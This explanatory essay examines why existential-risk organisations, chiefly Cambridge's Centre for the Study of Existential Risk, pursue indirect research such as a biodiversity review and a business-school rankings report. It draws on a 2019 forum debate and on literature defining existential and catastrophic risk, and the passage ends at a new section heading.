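# Why existential-risk organisations do indirect research alongside direct work

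## What counts as direct and indirect research

Existential-risk organisations are research centres, think tanks and campaign groups that try to prevent human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilisation. Much of what they publish deals directly with those dangers, but they have also written about endangered species, business schools and the faults of AI systems already in use. They usually defend this other work on practical grounds, saying that it wins the trust of governments, helps them reach other researchers or is required by a grant. Critics answer that few people work on the main dangers and that every such project takes some of those people's time. The two sides disagree partly about definitions and partly about how catastrophes happen.

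An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 with nearly the same definition. The second part covers catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a collapse that nobody ever rebuilds from or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are therefore one kind of global catastrophic risk.

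Researchers have proposed minimum death tolls for a global catastrophe, but they admit that the numbers are arbitrary. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, report a common threshold of 10% of the world's population and a stricter proposal of 25%. The 1918 influenza pandemic falls below both, since even the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is 5.4% of the people then alive. Existential risk has no equivalent threshold because it depends on whether recovery remains possible.

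Existential-risk organisations include university centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and, until it closed in 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London write mainly for officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley began by working on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under control, and campaign groups such as ControlAI lobby politicians and the public. A handful of wealthy donors supply much of the money, several of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial uses of money and time. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, $99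 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. These totals are cumulative, so they can only have grown since. Conventional academic funders also contribute, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped pay for the Cambridge centre's first conference on catastrophic risk.

Direct research is research whose own findings are meant to reduce an existential risk. Asteroid defence is the clearest example. In 2022 NASA's DART mission made what Sundaram and Mani call the first successful attempt to nudge an asteroid's trajectory. The research is valuable because anyone who has to deflect an asteroid in future will need to know how well that works.

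Indirect research is research valued mainly for what it brings the organisation or the field (standing, contacts, skills, funds), or for effects on existential risk through a long causal chain. In 2018 the journal *Futures* ran a special issue that grew out of the Cambridge conference, and one of its papers measured how well Korean cities were adapting to climate change, ageing and depopulation. Failures of town planning in Korea are not a plausible cause of human extinction. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, the editors, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, present the paper as a source of technique, because people who study unprecedented disasters could borrow its Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and revise their answers in between. An organisation that deliberately combines direct and indirect research has a mixed portfolio.

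### Four meanings of "indirect"

People use "indirect" for at least four different things, and a defence of one does nothing for the others.

"Indirect" can mean that a long causal chain separates the subject of the research from the catastrophe. Loss of insects might cause crop failures, which might cause famine, then war between nuclear states, then a collapse without recovery. The whole chain may not be believable even if each step is. If each of five steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the chain runs to its end about one time in thirty-two. A defender of such research can fairly reply that there are many such chains and that their probabilities add up, but would then need to estimate roughly how many there are and how likely each one is.

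Research can also be called indirect when it concerns a risk factor, something that is not itself an existential risk but makes one more likely or harder to survive. War between great powers is the usual example, since it would raise the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and hastily built AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems well short of human abilities could also be risk factors. Such systems could weaken cybersecurity or raise tension between states, which would worsen dangers otherwise unrelated to AI.

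Organisations also do research to gain standing, contacts or skills, and such a project could be worth doing even if its findings had no effect on any catastrophe. Standing mostly means credibility, the readiness of officials or scholars to take an organisation's claims seriously before checking them. It can also mean a researcher's place in their home discipline, the established academic subject in which they trained and in which peers judge their work. Some organisations hope to shift the Overton window, the range of ideas that policymakers treat as respectable at a given time. Gaining contacts and skills overlaps with field-building, which increases the number, competence and connections of people working on a problem.

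Finally, an organisation may do a piece of work because a funder or employer requires it. A grant may specify the subject, or a university may expect papers that its other departments recognise. The only benefit may be that the staff keep their salaries and the organisation keeps its place at the university.

A single report can be indirect in all four ways, but each way needs different evidence to justify it. A long chain or a risk factor needs an argument about how the world works. Credibility needs evidence of how particular officials behaved afterwards, and a funder's requirement can be checked in the contract. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers researchers a form that separates direct effects on existential risk from "diffuse" ones and asks them to name the factors that contribute to the diffuse ones. The form is useful for making claims about chains and factors more rigorous,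 but neither heading covers a paper written for credibility, such as one meant to get its author into a meeting.

### Concentrated or widely spread danger

Research on biodiversity can be direct or indirect, depending on where most of the danger lies. If it lies in a few hazards, such as engineered pandemics and AI that its makers cannot control, a study of declining pollinators is indirect because it is connected to the danger only through a long chain of causes. If civilisation is most likely to collapse through many weaknesses that make one another worse, the decline of pollinators is one of those weaknesses, and a study of it may be direct research.

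Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first came out in 2018, argue for the picture of many interacting weaknesses. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid. Their complaint is that researchers have looked at too few of the roads that lead there, and they borrow a formula from disaster studies to show what is missing:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

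The hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets the harm in, such as buildings that fall when the ground shakes. Exposure is the meeting of the two: the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. In the paper's own summary, a hazard is "what kills us" and a vulnerability is "how we die". Because the terms multiply, halving the vulnerability lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the hazard. (Nobody has units for any of the three at the scale of a civilisation, so the formula is a way of organising research and cannot yield a number.)

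Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, with categories that mostly match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Type of vulnerability | How it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontological | From existing as humans on Earth | Constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | Through failure to act | No asteroid defence in place; weak global institutions for managing crises |
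| Active | Through careless action | The same few staple crops everywhere, open to one engineered disease |
| Intentional | On purpose | Nuclear missiles ready for launch on a warning that may be false |

They classify exposure in a similar way and include damage to the natural environment in it. They list overfishing and deforestation as activities that could limit human development in the long run, even if most people hardly notice them now. Under this scheme, a biodiversity researcher is working on exposure, one of the terms of the equation.

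The paper also warns that a tidy technical remedy, such as a subsidy for AI safety research, may tempt governments to stop there and leave weak institutions unchanged. A remedy for one danger can also worsen another. AI-aided surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime pick its targets, or expose nuclear forces that had been safe because nobody could find them.

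Liu and colleagues cite historical studies of civilisations that declined slowly and, once weakened, collapsed after small shocks. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add research on the fossil record suggesting that communities of species had already lost resilience before an asteroid or massive volcanism wiped them out. Both findings support the claim that vulnerability matters, but they give less support to the claim that slow collapse is a likely route to an existential outcome, since humanity survived the fall of these civilisations. Liu and colleagues say the slower routes are "potentially more likely" than the spectacular ones, but they offer no estimate.

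They also concede that for a small set of enormous hazards, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and one can only deal with the hazard itself. Their examples are exotic, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth unliveable. But if uncontrolled superintelligence also belongs in that set, most of the narrower view still holds, at least for anyone who thinks AI is the largest danger.

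Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from indirect ones. A "direct" risk, they say, seems to be one that someone can turn into a fairly short story ending in extinction. Telling such stories takes imagination, so dangers with little data, like AI, can rank above dangers with a great deal, like climate change. They warn that a field searching for the single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They also doubt that anyone can sort catastrophes by their effect on the whole human future, noting that economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead. They would replace the question "Is this an existential risk?" with the question of how much a given process, in a given state of the world, raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible pathways.

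Cremer and Kemp's replacement question is better than the one they reject. But if nobody knows enough to call biodiversity loss indirect, nobody knows enough to call it direct either, and an organisation must still decide whom to hire. Part of their AI example is also dated. They first wrote in 2021 about dangers from "a system that has never been built", and AI systems have become far more capable since. Researchers still need to argue how a capable system would lead to human extinction, but less of that argument now concerns hypothetical systems.

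The narrower view starts from the scarcity of resources. Bostrom contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough odds for the main dangers over the coming century. Sundaram and Mani report his figures as about 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe from all causes, 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes. If those are roughly right, halving the danger from AI would reduce the risk by five percentage points, 500 times as much as eliminating the danger from supervolcanoes. Ord's scheme leaves room for spending on risk factors but puts the direct risks first.

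Those odds are one person's judgement, as Ord says himself, and critics have attacked them. Sundaram and Mani cite Cassidy and Mani's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century, against Ord's 1 in 10,000. But Cassidy and Mani's figure is the chance that a huge eruption happens, while Ord's is the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's future for good. The chance that people survive the eruption and rebuild could explain most of the gap.

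The same point supplies the narrower view's reply to the theory of many weaknesses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "risk" that discussions of cascading failure tend to run together. One is expected loss, the average harm over everything that might happen:

$$R = \mathbb{E}[g(X_1, \dots, X_n; \mathcal{D})]$$

Here the $X_i$ are disturbances in different domains, $\mathcal{D}$ describes how the domains depend on one another and respond, and $g$ combines these into a total loss. The other meaning is the probability of one particular catastrophe, and no formula converts the first into the second. If a conservation programme prevents a famine that would have killed a hundred million people, but from which the world would have recovered, expected loss falls a great deal while the probability of extinction may not change. The paper holds that calling a cascade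 existential requires a further causal argument for why it would end in extinction or in permanent loss of civilisation or human agency, even though routes to survival or restoration remain.

This demand seems right, and the theory of many weaknesses can sometimes meet it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) tries to do so for AI, where people also disagree about whether to fear one decisive event or an accumulation of smaller harms. In the paper's account of accumulating harms, initial disturbances spread through connected systems and their effects compound until the whole system passes a threshold and changes state. This sequence at least shows which steps still need evidence. For biodiversity, the step with the least support is the threshold. Kareiva and Carranza, in the same special issue of *Futures*, argue that the greatest environmental danger lies in human ignorance of how ecosystems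 collapse. That ignorance is a reason to study ecosystems, but it also means that nobody can yet say whether a threshold exists.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh want room for both kinds of work and argue that one need not come at the expense of the other. They may well be right about the field as a whole, since a conservation biologist who takes up existential risk probably wouldn't have worked on AI otherwise. But an individual researcher who spends more time on one kind of work has less for the other. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledge that a broad approach makes it hard to set strict limits on the subject. Critics fear dilution, in which "existential risk" loses meaning or focus because it is applied to many lesser problems.

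### How big the field is

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give the best available count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Software then clustered documents that cite the same references, on the assumption that papers with similar reference lists discuss the same subject. The team discarded documents with little or no connection to the rest, read titles and abstracts, and voted to exclude clusters that used the words in another sense, for example about a patient's illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

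The literature has grown from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, closely followed by climate change. Other clusters cover pandemics, governance, and food security after a disaster. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which surprised Jehn and colleagues. Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60% of the publications. Around 75% of authors are men, based on a program that estimates gender from first names. The ten most prolific authors are all men, and many of them work at a few institutions, including the Cambridge and Oxford centres.

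These numbers come from a search for certain words, so they can include a paper that mentions existential risk once in passing but leave out a technical paper on controlling AI that never mentions it. Sundaram and Mani add that such searches miss much of the field's output, which appears in reports, online forums and shared documents. The clusters don't show the share of direct research either. The AI cluster, which sounds the most direct, mixes papers on human extinction with papers on near-term AI issues, such as bias in systems now in use. The count does show that a few institutions are prominent in the field, and that the field is small enough for a year of one researcher's time to be a noticeable part of the total.

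### Judging a particular project

One can judge a particular project without settling where the danger is, by asking what the indirect work achieved, whether that would have happened anyway, and what resources the work used.

The gain has to be something that happened and can be checked, such as an invitation to advise a ministry, a changed paragraph in a national risk plan, or a former trainee now in a relevant job. "Credibility with government" is too vague. If the claimed gain is a reduction in risk, whether through a long chain of effects or by lessening a risk factor, the organisation should explain the steps.

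It is harder to tell whether an indirect project led to a later benefit, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Suppose a centre publishes a report on flooding and a ministry then consults the centre about pandemics. If the centre's director already sat on the ministry's advisory board, the flood report may have added little. Helpful evidence includes the timing of the consultation, statements from the officials concerned, and comparison with a similar organisation that did only direct work.

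Indirect research mostly takes up the time of people who could have done something else, and it may also cause confusion about what the organisation is for. How much it takes away from work on the main dangers depends heavily on who does it. A report by an outside specialist on a separate grant may take away almost nothing, while the same report by the only staff member who understands engineered viruses could take away a great deal. When a funder requires the research, refusing it also means losing the grant, so the fair comparison is with what the organisation could have done with its remaining money.

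## The Cambridge centre, the biodiversity review and the business-school report

In April 2019 researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had to defend some of their indirect research in public. They had written a progress report for the centre's management board, the *Six Month Report* (2019), and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. Readers asked what two of the listed achievements had to do with human extinction.

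The British government had asked Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who chaired CSER's management board, to lead a worldwide review of the economics of biodiversity. Ellen Quigley, a new CSER researcher, had written a report with a co-author called *Business School Rankings for the 21st Century*. They argued that published rankings strongly influence business schools, and that the rankings give more weight to graduates' salaries than to what the schools teach.

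A commenter named John led the criticism of the biodiversity review, and another led the criticism of the business-school report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's co-director and an editor of the *Futures* special issue, answered the critics together with his colleague Haydn Belfield.

CSER listed ten publications from the period, and on a generous count four of them deal with existential risk or the future of AI. The rest include a philosophy paper on the unfairness of being born to badly off parents and a paper on funding science by lottery. Nobody asked about those, perhaps because people expect a university philosopher to publish philosophy. The biodiversity review and the business-school report stood out because CSER had listed both as highlights.

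### Whether biodiversity loss threatens humanity

Belfield first answered that biodiversity loss and sudden changes in ecosystems contribute to existential risk, and that Dasgupta's review might influence policy in Britain and abroad. John asked how they contribute and how large the risk is. He also asked whether 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, should start sending people into conservation science.

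John himself thought the risk negligible. He pointed to the Eocene, a warm period he dated to about 65 million years ago (it began about 56 million years ago), when there were thousands fewer genera, or groups of related species, than today. Humans have driven about 1% of species extinct, and he estimated that it would take at least 200 years at current rates to return to Eocene levels. Since new species flourished in the Eocene, he saw no reason why a similar world should be uninhabitable for people. The comparison shows that a planet with fewer kinds of organism can be full of life. It is much weaker evidence that billions of people could keep feeding themselves during the decline, since no Eocene species depended on farming.

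His other arguments are better. Most of what people get from ecosystems, such as clean water and pollination, depends on the species living nearby, not on the global total. When Polynesian settlers wiped out many of Hawaii's species, the loss barely affected ecosystems elsewhere. If such damage builds up gradually, other regions can also see it and change course. John thought that it usually does build up gradually, and that there was very little evidence of ecosystems flipping suddenly under pressure. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed about the evidence, and added that a project to review it had struggled to find enough in the literature.

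John then used one of CSER's own references against it. Belfield had cited the paper by Kareiva and Carranza, who worried that nobody understands how ecosystems collapse. But in a passage that John quoted at length, they doubted that species loss would be existential. Researchers had proposed a safety limit of 0.001% of species lost per year, and Kareiva and Carranza found little evidence of a threshold there. In small experiments, plants do grow less well when local species disappear, but local diversity often holds steady because species from elsewhere move in. They thought losing 90% of all species could plausibly be apocalyptic, though nobody was forecasting it. Losing half was plausible, but they could not see how that would end civilisation if the number of species in each place stayed about the same. They concluded that extinctions are "ethical and spiritual losses, but perhaps not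 an existential risk".

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, an essay from the same online community, argues that even if 99% of species were gone, people would probably be tracking and managing the few that kept them alive, so the result would look more like a farming disaster than an unforeseen collapse. The essay also argues that the possible causes of so large a loss, such as war or a bioweapon, are all bigger catastrophes in their own right. This second argument is more convincing. It leaves open that damaged ecosystems might make it harder for survivors of a war or a pandemic to recover, which would make ecological damage a risk factor, though the essay rates it a small one.

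Belfield retreated to roughly that position. He wanted researchers to examine whether ecosystem shifts worsen other risks or help overwhelm a society already under strain. John replied that the same could be true of every political and economic problem, and that he had not yet seen evidence that biodiversity loss was among the important ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded more. He said that CSER had no official position, that he knew of nobody who thought biodiversity loss was a direct existential risk on current evidence, and that his own non-expert view was close to Kareiva and Carranza's. He would not have told 80,000 Hours to make it a priority. But he thought people who study global catastrophes should monitor it, because the change has no precedent in human history and nobody knew what the plausible worst case was. He also cited an estimate that failing to stop the loss could cost the equivalent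 of 7% of world GDP a year. John answered that the estimate was extremely uncertain according to its own source, and that many things, such as badly designed taxes, are expensive without threatening human survival.

By the end, nobody in the thread was defending the review as direct research. The remaining case for it rested on a risk factor of unknown size and whatever CSER might gain from its chairman's appointment.

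### From business-school rankings to existential risk

Belfield's case for the business-school report was short. Climate change contributes to existential risk, and if business schools taught more about sustainability, the next generation of business leaders might behave differently. The critic wrote out what has to be true for this to work:

1. Climate change is a relatively large risk factor for existential catastrophe.
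2. Making businesses more sustainable is a relatively effective way to deal with climate change.
3. More teaching about sustainability makes businesses and their leaders more sustainable.
4. Changing the rankings changes what the schools teach.

The critic accepted the fourth link and doubted the rest. The critic had understood from a presentation of a forthcoming CSER article that the centre considered climate change a non-negligible risk factor, but not a relatively large one. There were also more direct ways to change how companies behave, such as carbon taxes or campaigns aimed at particular firms.

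If, purely for illustration, each link has an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 6% of the time. The critic granted the fourth link, and raising its chance to 90% brings the total to about 11%. But the list leaves out a step, because the publishers of the rankings must also change their criteria as a result of the report. If that step has an even chance too, the total falls back to about 6%. The first two links are also matters of degree, so a yes-or-no estimate describes them poorly.

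A 6% chance of success is not damning in itself, since many good research projects have worse odds. The bigger problem is that even complete success would achieve little. Some managers would run their companies somewhat more sustainably, which would slightly weaken one of many risk factors.

The critic thought that CSER's justification encouraged what they called, "for lack of a better term", the good-by-association fallacy, which is to conclude that a project is a good use of resources because it addresses an important cause. That conclusion also requires the project to do more good than other uses of the same money and time. Belfield's answers had the same gap. He had connected the rankings to climate change and climate change to existential risk without saying how strong either connection was.

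None of this arithmetic applies to reputation. If business leaders who read the report came away thinking that CSER does competent work, they would think so whether or not a single school changed its courses. One can write the value of the project as

$$V = pB + R - C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the chain holds, $B$ is the benefit if it does, $R$ is the value of the standing and contacts that CSER gains, and $C$ is the value of what the staff could have done instead. Since $p$ multiplies only $B$, the report could be worthwhile with a hopeless chain, provided that $R$ is larger than $C$.

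But then a defender has to argue separately for $R$, which depends on somebody noticing the report, thinking better of CSER because of it, having some say over a serious danger, and later acting differently as a result. The editors who rank business schools have no say over pandemic planning or AI. Investors are better candidates, because Quigley's main research was on how large institutional investors can address climate change and biodiversity loss, and the report may have helped her to meet them. But those contacts would mostly help with further environmental work.

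Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that Quigley had done most of the work on the report in 2018 for a project at Cambridge's Judge Business School, before she joined CSER's payroll part-time in January 2019. CSER gave some input and put its name on the report. He was happy for it to do so because the report was good, had a well-planned strategic aim, fell within the centre's remit on climate and offered chances to meet people. After it was published, Quigley moved to projects that mattered more for global catastrophic risk. He said that she might supervise somebody else on a follow-up, but only with money that could not have gone to existential risk.

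The biodiversity review took even fewer of CSER's resources. Dasgupta was a professor who was not supported by CSER's grants, and he would surely have kept working on biodiversity if the centre had never existed. Both projects required so little from CSER that they provide little evidence on whether indirect research is worth doing when it takes up the time of someone who would otherwise be working on engineered viruses.

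### Three reasons and two constraints

Ó hÉigeartaigh's general defence was that a centre can have good grounds for taking on indirect projects, and isn't necessarily failing to set priorities when it does. He gave three reasons for choosing such work and two outside constraints that can lead a centre to do it even when it would prefer not to.

His first reason was that there is sometimes good evidence that an indirect route works, either alone or as part of a wider set of activities. He thought that reducing existential risk would take a few big actions at the right moments, made possible by many smaller, more scattered ones. This is a milder form of the claim that danger is widely spread. It may be true, but it can't justify any particular small action. Neither he nor Belfield produced much evidence that the indirect route worked for biodiversity or business schools.

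Ó hÉigeartaigh's next argument was about networks and credibility. He argued that Dasgupta's appointment would show officials that people associated with existential risk ("a flaky-seeming topic not so long ago") do good work and can help governments with problems already inside the Overton window. Officials might then take less familiar dangers more seriously. This is plausible, but Dasgupta already had standing with the government, which, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself said, chose him for his earlier work in the field. CSER would share in that standing only if officials knew that he chaired its board and thought it mattered.

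His third reason was skill in dealing with institutions, which he called "the machinery of the world". People who take part in a government review learn how officials handle large risks and can later apply that knowledge to other dangers. The biodiversity review is a poor example of this, because Dasgupta presumably learned the most from running it, and he was unlikely to spend the following years lobbying about AI.

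CSER's own guide to policy work has better examples. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, describes six cases in which the centre's researchers dealt with governments or international bodies. In one, researchers helped intergovernmental organisations set up systems for spotting future problems. They studied the organisation, designed a method with its staff and coached them through the first use. The guide's advice from this case is to start small, because a job done well can lead to larger ones. The researchers could later use the same skills on pandemics or AI. But other cases taught similar skills on subjects much closer to the main dangers, such as the negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, so staff don't need to study a distant subject to learn how institutions work.

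The first of the two constraints is funding. Few centres get all their money from donors who care mainly about existential risk, and other funders set terms. CSER's grants were often tied to projects. For example, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* mentions three posts for *A Science of Global Risk*, a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Quigley's salary came partly from a centre for endowment management at the business school, which helps explain why she worked on investors.

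The other constraint is that researchers need to keep up their reputation in their home discipline to be useful to the field. This probably explains the philosophy papers on CSER's list better than any chain of causes does. This need can also conflict with seeking credibility with governments. Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that policy work takes time away from academic research, and that applications for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed publications but none for policy engagement. A young researcher at such a centre may therefore have to fit work on human extinction around papers for the home discipline and reports for officials.

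These constraints explain why a centre does indirect work, but they do not show that the work is useful. However, a centre that refused a restricted grant would also lose the money.

### Political attention and timing

John had another objection, which would hold even if biodiversity loss were a modest risk factor. Politicians have only so much attention for existential risk, he argued, and a centre like CSER uses some of it up by asking them to think about biodiversity. On this view, Dasgupta's influence made things worse because it made him better able to distract policymakers from the real dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he did not expect Dasgupta to present biodiversity loss as an existential risk. Another participant doubted that the presentation mattered, because a call for attention to a lesser problem is still a distraction, however many caveats come with it.

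Ó hÉigeartaigh answered, based on his own dealings with policymakers, that attention is not zero-sum. He said there was "a huge, huge space" for governments to care more about existential risk. The government had already decided to work on biodiversity and economic growth, and helping it would not take attention away from existential risk.

He seems to be right about this case. Had Dasgupta refused, ministers would most likely have found another economist and spent as many hours on biodiversity. The claim is weaker as a general rule, because a minister or committee can read only so many briefings in a week, and a centre that gets one meeting has to choose what to talk about. Rios Rojas and colleagues partly acknowledge this in CSER's own guide, where they suggest that researchers who ask a government to spend more on one thing could also recommend spending less on another. They also recommend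 starting with a few members of Parliament rather than courting many at once.

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the field needs "purists" and that it would at some point have to press governments hard about one particular danger. But he thought most people in the field would agree that it was too early to do this for nanotechnology or for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagreed about whether the time had come for nuclear weapons. With biological dangers, he thought it productive to widen the range of risks that officials already took seriously, which is easier for people who have proved useful on ordinary biosecurity. In the meantime, he thought the field should do the research to find answers and build the expertise and contacts it would need later.

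His view of AI dates from 2019. Campaign groups such as ControlAI now warn politicians about the danger directly, and they don't think it is too early. This affects his case for indirect work, which was partly about how to use the time before researchers know what to ask of a government. During that time, they lose little by getting to know the government through other subjects. They lose much more by doing so once they have a definite request and believe the danger is near. They still need contacts by then, though, and an organisation that ignored officials until 2026 would have few. So the same biodiversity project could have been sensible in 2019 and a mistake now.

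### The reply about dilution

The critic of the business-school report accepted much of this and had not meant to accuse CSER of misunderstanding priorities. The critic also agreed that a centre working with officials and other researchers will probably produce some work that bears only indirectly on existential risk. But outsiders can't see why a centre chose a given project. When a list of achievements mixes direct and indirect work without explanation, readers may conclude that anything loosely connected to an important cause is worth doing.

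The critic also pointed out that even if the best realistic portfolio is a mixed one, CSER's own mix may not be the best. More indirect work would probably bring existential-risk organisations into the mainstream faster, but also increase the danger that the term "existential risk" would be diluted and that other organisations would adopt it for their own purposes. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already apologised for having no more time, and nobody in the thread discussed how much indirect work is enough.

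The thread contained a small sign of dilution. The critic, thanking Belfield for some links, said they had not known that CSER ran projects to promote sustainability. If an attentive reader of the centre's output was unsure what it was for, a busy official might be too. CSER could easily have remedied part of this by adding a sentence to each item saying whether it valued the project for its findings, for the contacts it brought or because a grant required it. That would not stop other people from stretching the term, but it would have answered most of the thread's questions in advance.

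### What came of the two projects

The Treasury published Dasgupta's review, *The Economics of Biodiversity*, in February 2021. Dasgupta treats nature as an asset that humanity is running down, and he warns in his headline messages that ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs may pass tipping points, with catastrophic consequences for economies and human well-being. The harm he describes there stops short of human extinction, which is the sort of framing Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also said that the review might at most raise some worst-case scenarios and refer them to centres like CSER for further study, which would have been a real gain for work on extreme risks.

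CSER did not claim such a gain when it had an obvious chance to. British universities periodically submit evidence of their research's effects to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework. Rios Rojas and colleagues reproduce the summary of CSER's 2021 submission, which mentions a parliamentary group, a campaign for a bill and changes in how AI researchers publish their work, but not the biodiversity review or the business-school report. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* page, a short public statement of the centre's influence, makes the same claims and mentions Dasgupta only in connection with a Vatican workshop on the ethics of climate change. Rios Rojas and colleagues also list 51 organisations with which CSER had worked on policy, including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the environment department, but not the Treasury, which commissioned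 the biodiversity review.

These omissions are weak evidence, because the assessment credits research to particular departments and the review belonged more naturally to the economists. But if the appointment had helped CSER gain access to the Treasury, one would expect some mention of it.

The business-school report had a quicker result. It was presented in Davos and Shanghai, and according to CSER the *Financial Times* announced a "complete review of their methodology" four days later. CSER said that it had contributed to decisions by the two leading publishers of business-school rankings to review their methods. Four days is a very short time for a newspaper to be persuaded by a report and announce a new policy. Two dozen business leaders had also signed a letter to the paper in support, so the report was probably one part of a prepared campaign, and the paper may already have been considering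 a change. Its article of 27 January 2019 was headlined "As business schools rethink what they do, so must the FT". Still, a named organisation announced a specific action soon after publication, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most policy research. It is evidence about the step from the report to a change in the rankings, which the critic's list left out, but not about the three links that the critic doubted.

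### CSER's policy record

The centre's larger claims about its influence also need care. The summary for the national assessment credits the team with "creating a new All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations". All-party groups are informal groups of members of both Houses of Parliament, with no power to make law or spend public money. In its 2019 report, CSER had said more modestly that Cambridge students set up the group and CSER researchers mentored them. The two accounts are compatible if mentoring counts as creating, but the earlier one gives the students more credit. The group was still useful to the field. It held an event in Parliament on whether Britain was ready for a pandemic, where researchers from CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute spoke, and by spring 2019 it had hired two coordinators.

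The summary also says that CSER inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and that it changed international norms on publishing AI research and assessing risks. A campaign for a bill is a weaker result than a law. The claim about norms is harder to check, because many people were arguing about the publication of AI research at the time. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to trace the effect of policy work or claim credit for it, and that sometimes officials never use the advice. Their evidence comes mostly from inside the centre. They surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six and held a focus group with 26, but spoke to only one policymaker.

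Some items in the 2019 report are easier to verify. CSER and Future of Humanity Institute researchers sent advice on the international governance of AI to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. The panel received more than 150 submissions and chose this one as one of five to highlight at an online meeting. Two CSER researchers also commented on the European Union's draft ethics guidelines for AI, drawing on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on AI security threats to which the centre had contributed. CSER said this "helped influence" the final guidelines but gave no example of a changed passage.

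All of these successes came from work on AI, pandemics or future generations, which is a problem for the strong form of the credibility argument. If CSER had needed its work on biodiversity or business schools to get a hearing, the published record would probably include an official who first met the centre through one of those subjects and later consulted it about AI or pandemics. It includes no such official. A general reputation for sound work on many subjects may have helped in ways that nobody recorded. The centre also had other sources of standing, including the Cambridge name and Martin Rees, a member of the House of Lords who often spoke about existential risk in public.

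A milder version of the argument is still defensible. In its next report, CSER named field-building as one of its three main goals, alongside understanding existential risk and developing strategies to reduce it. For field-building, it can be reasonable to welcome an economist or a business-school researcher who brings new contacts and uses almost none of the centre's resources. The centre was small enough for such additions to matter. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) records that it had grown from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016.

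### Paying for some of the work and not the rest

Later critics still found the centre's output very uneven. After a presentation of CSER's work on the same forum, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has evaluated many organisations in effective altruism, wrote that some parts of the centre seemed fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight". He guessed that the best work was worth at least a hundred times as much as the worst, and asked whether a donor could fund only some parts.

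To see why a spread that wide would matter, imagine a centre with ten projects of equal cost, one worth 100 units and nine worth one unit each. The best project provides 92% of the value for a tenth of the money. Closing the other nine would seem sensible unless they supply the reputation or staff that the best one needs. However, Sempere was giving an impression and had not measured anything. Research of every kind varies enormously in value, and people are often bad at predicting which projects will be good.

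Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, replied for CSER. He said he had no well-developed view on how the centre's lines of work compared, and that if some looked more useful in his presentation, this might be because he knew them better and could explain them in more detail. He said donors could support a single line of research, and often did. Large academic funders tended to pay for work on a particular risk and wanted to be sure their money went there. Individual donors had made similar arrangements. The online donation form did not offer the choice, but they could specify it by email.

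This partly answers the complaint about mixed portfolios, because a donor who cares only about engineered pandemics need not pay for research on investors. It works less well when the centre also has money it can spend as it likes. If CSER had planned to spend £100,000 of its own on pandemic research and a donor then gives £100,000 for it, the centre can move its own money elsewhere and the amount of pandemic research stays the same. A donor who wants to avoid this has to ask what the centre would have spent on the work without the gift.

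## The Future of Humanity Institute and research done to satisfy funders and a university

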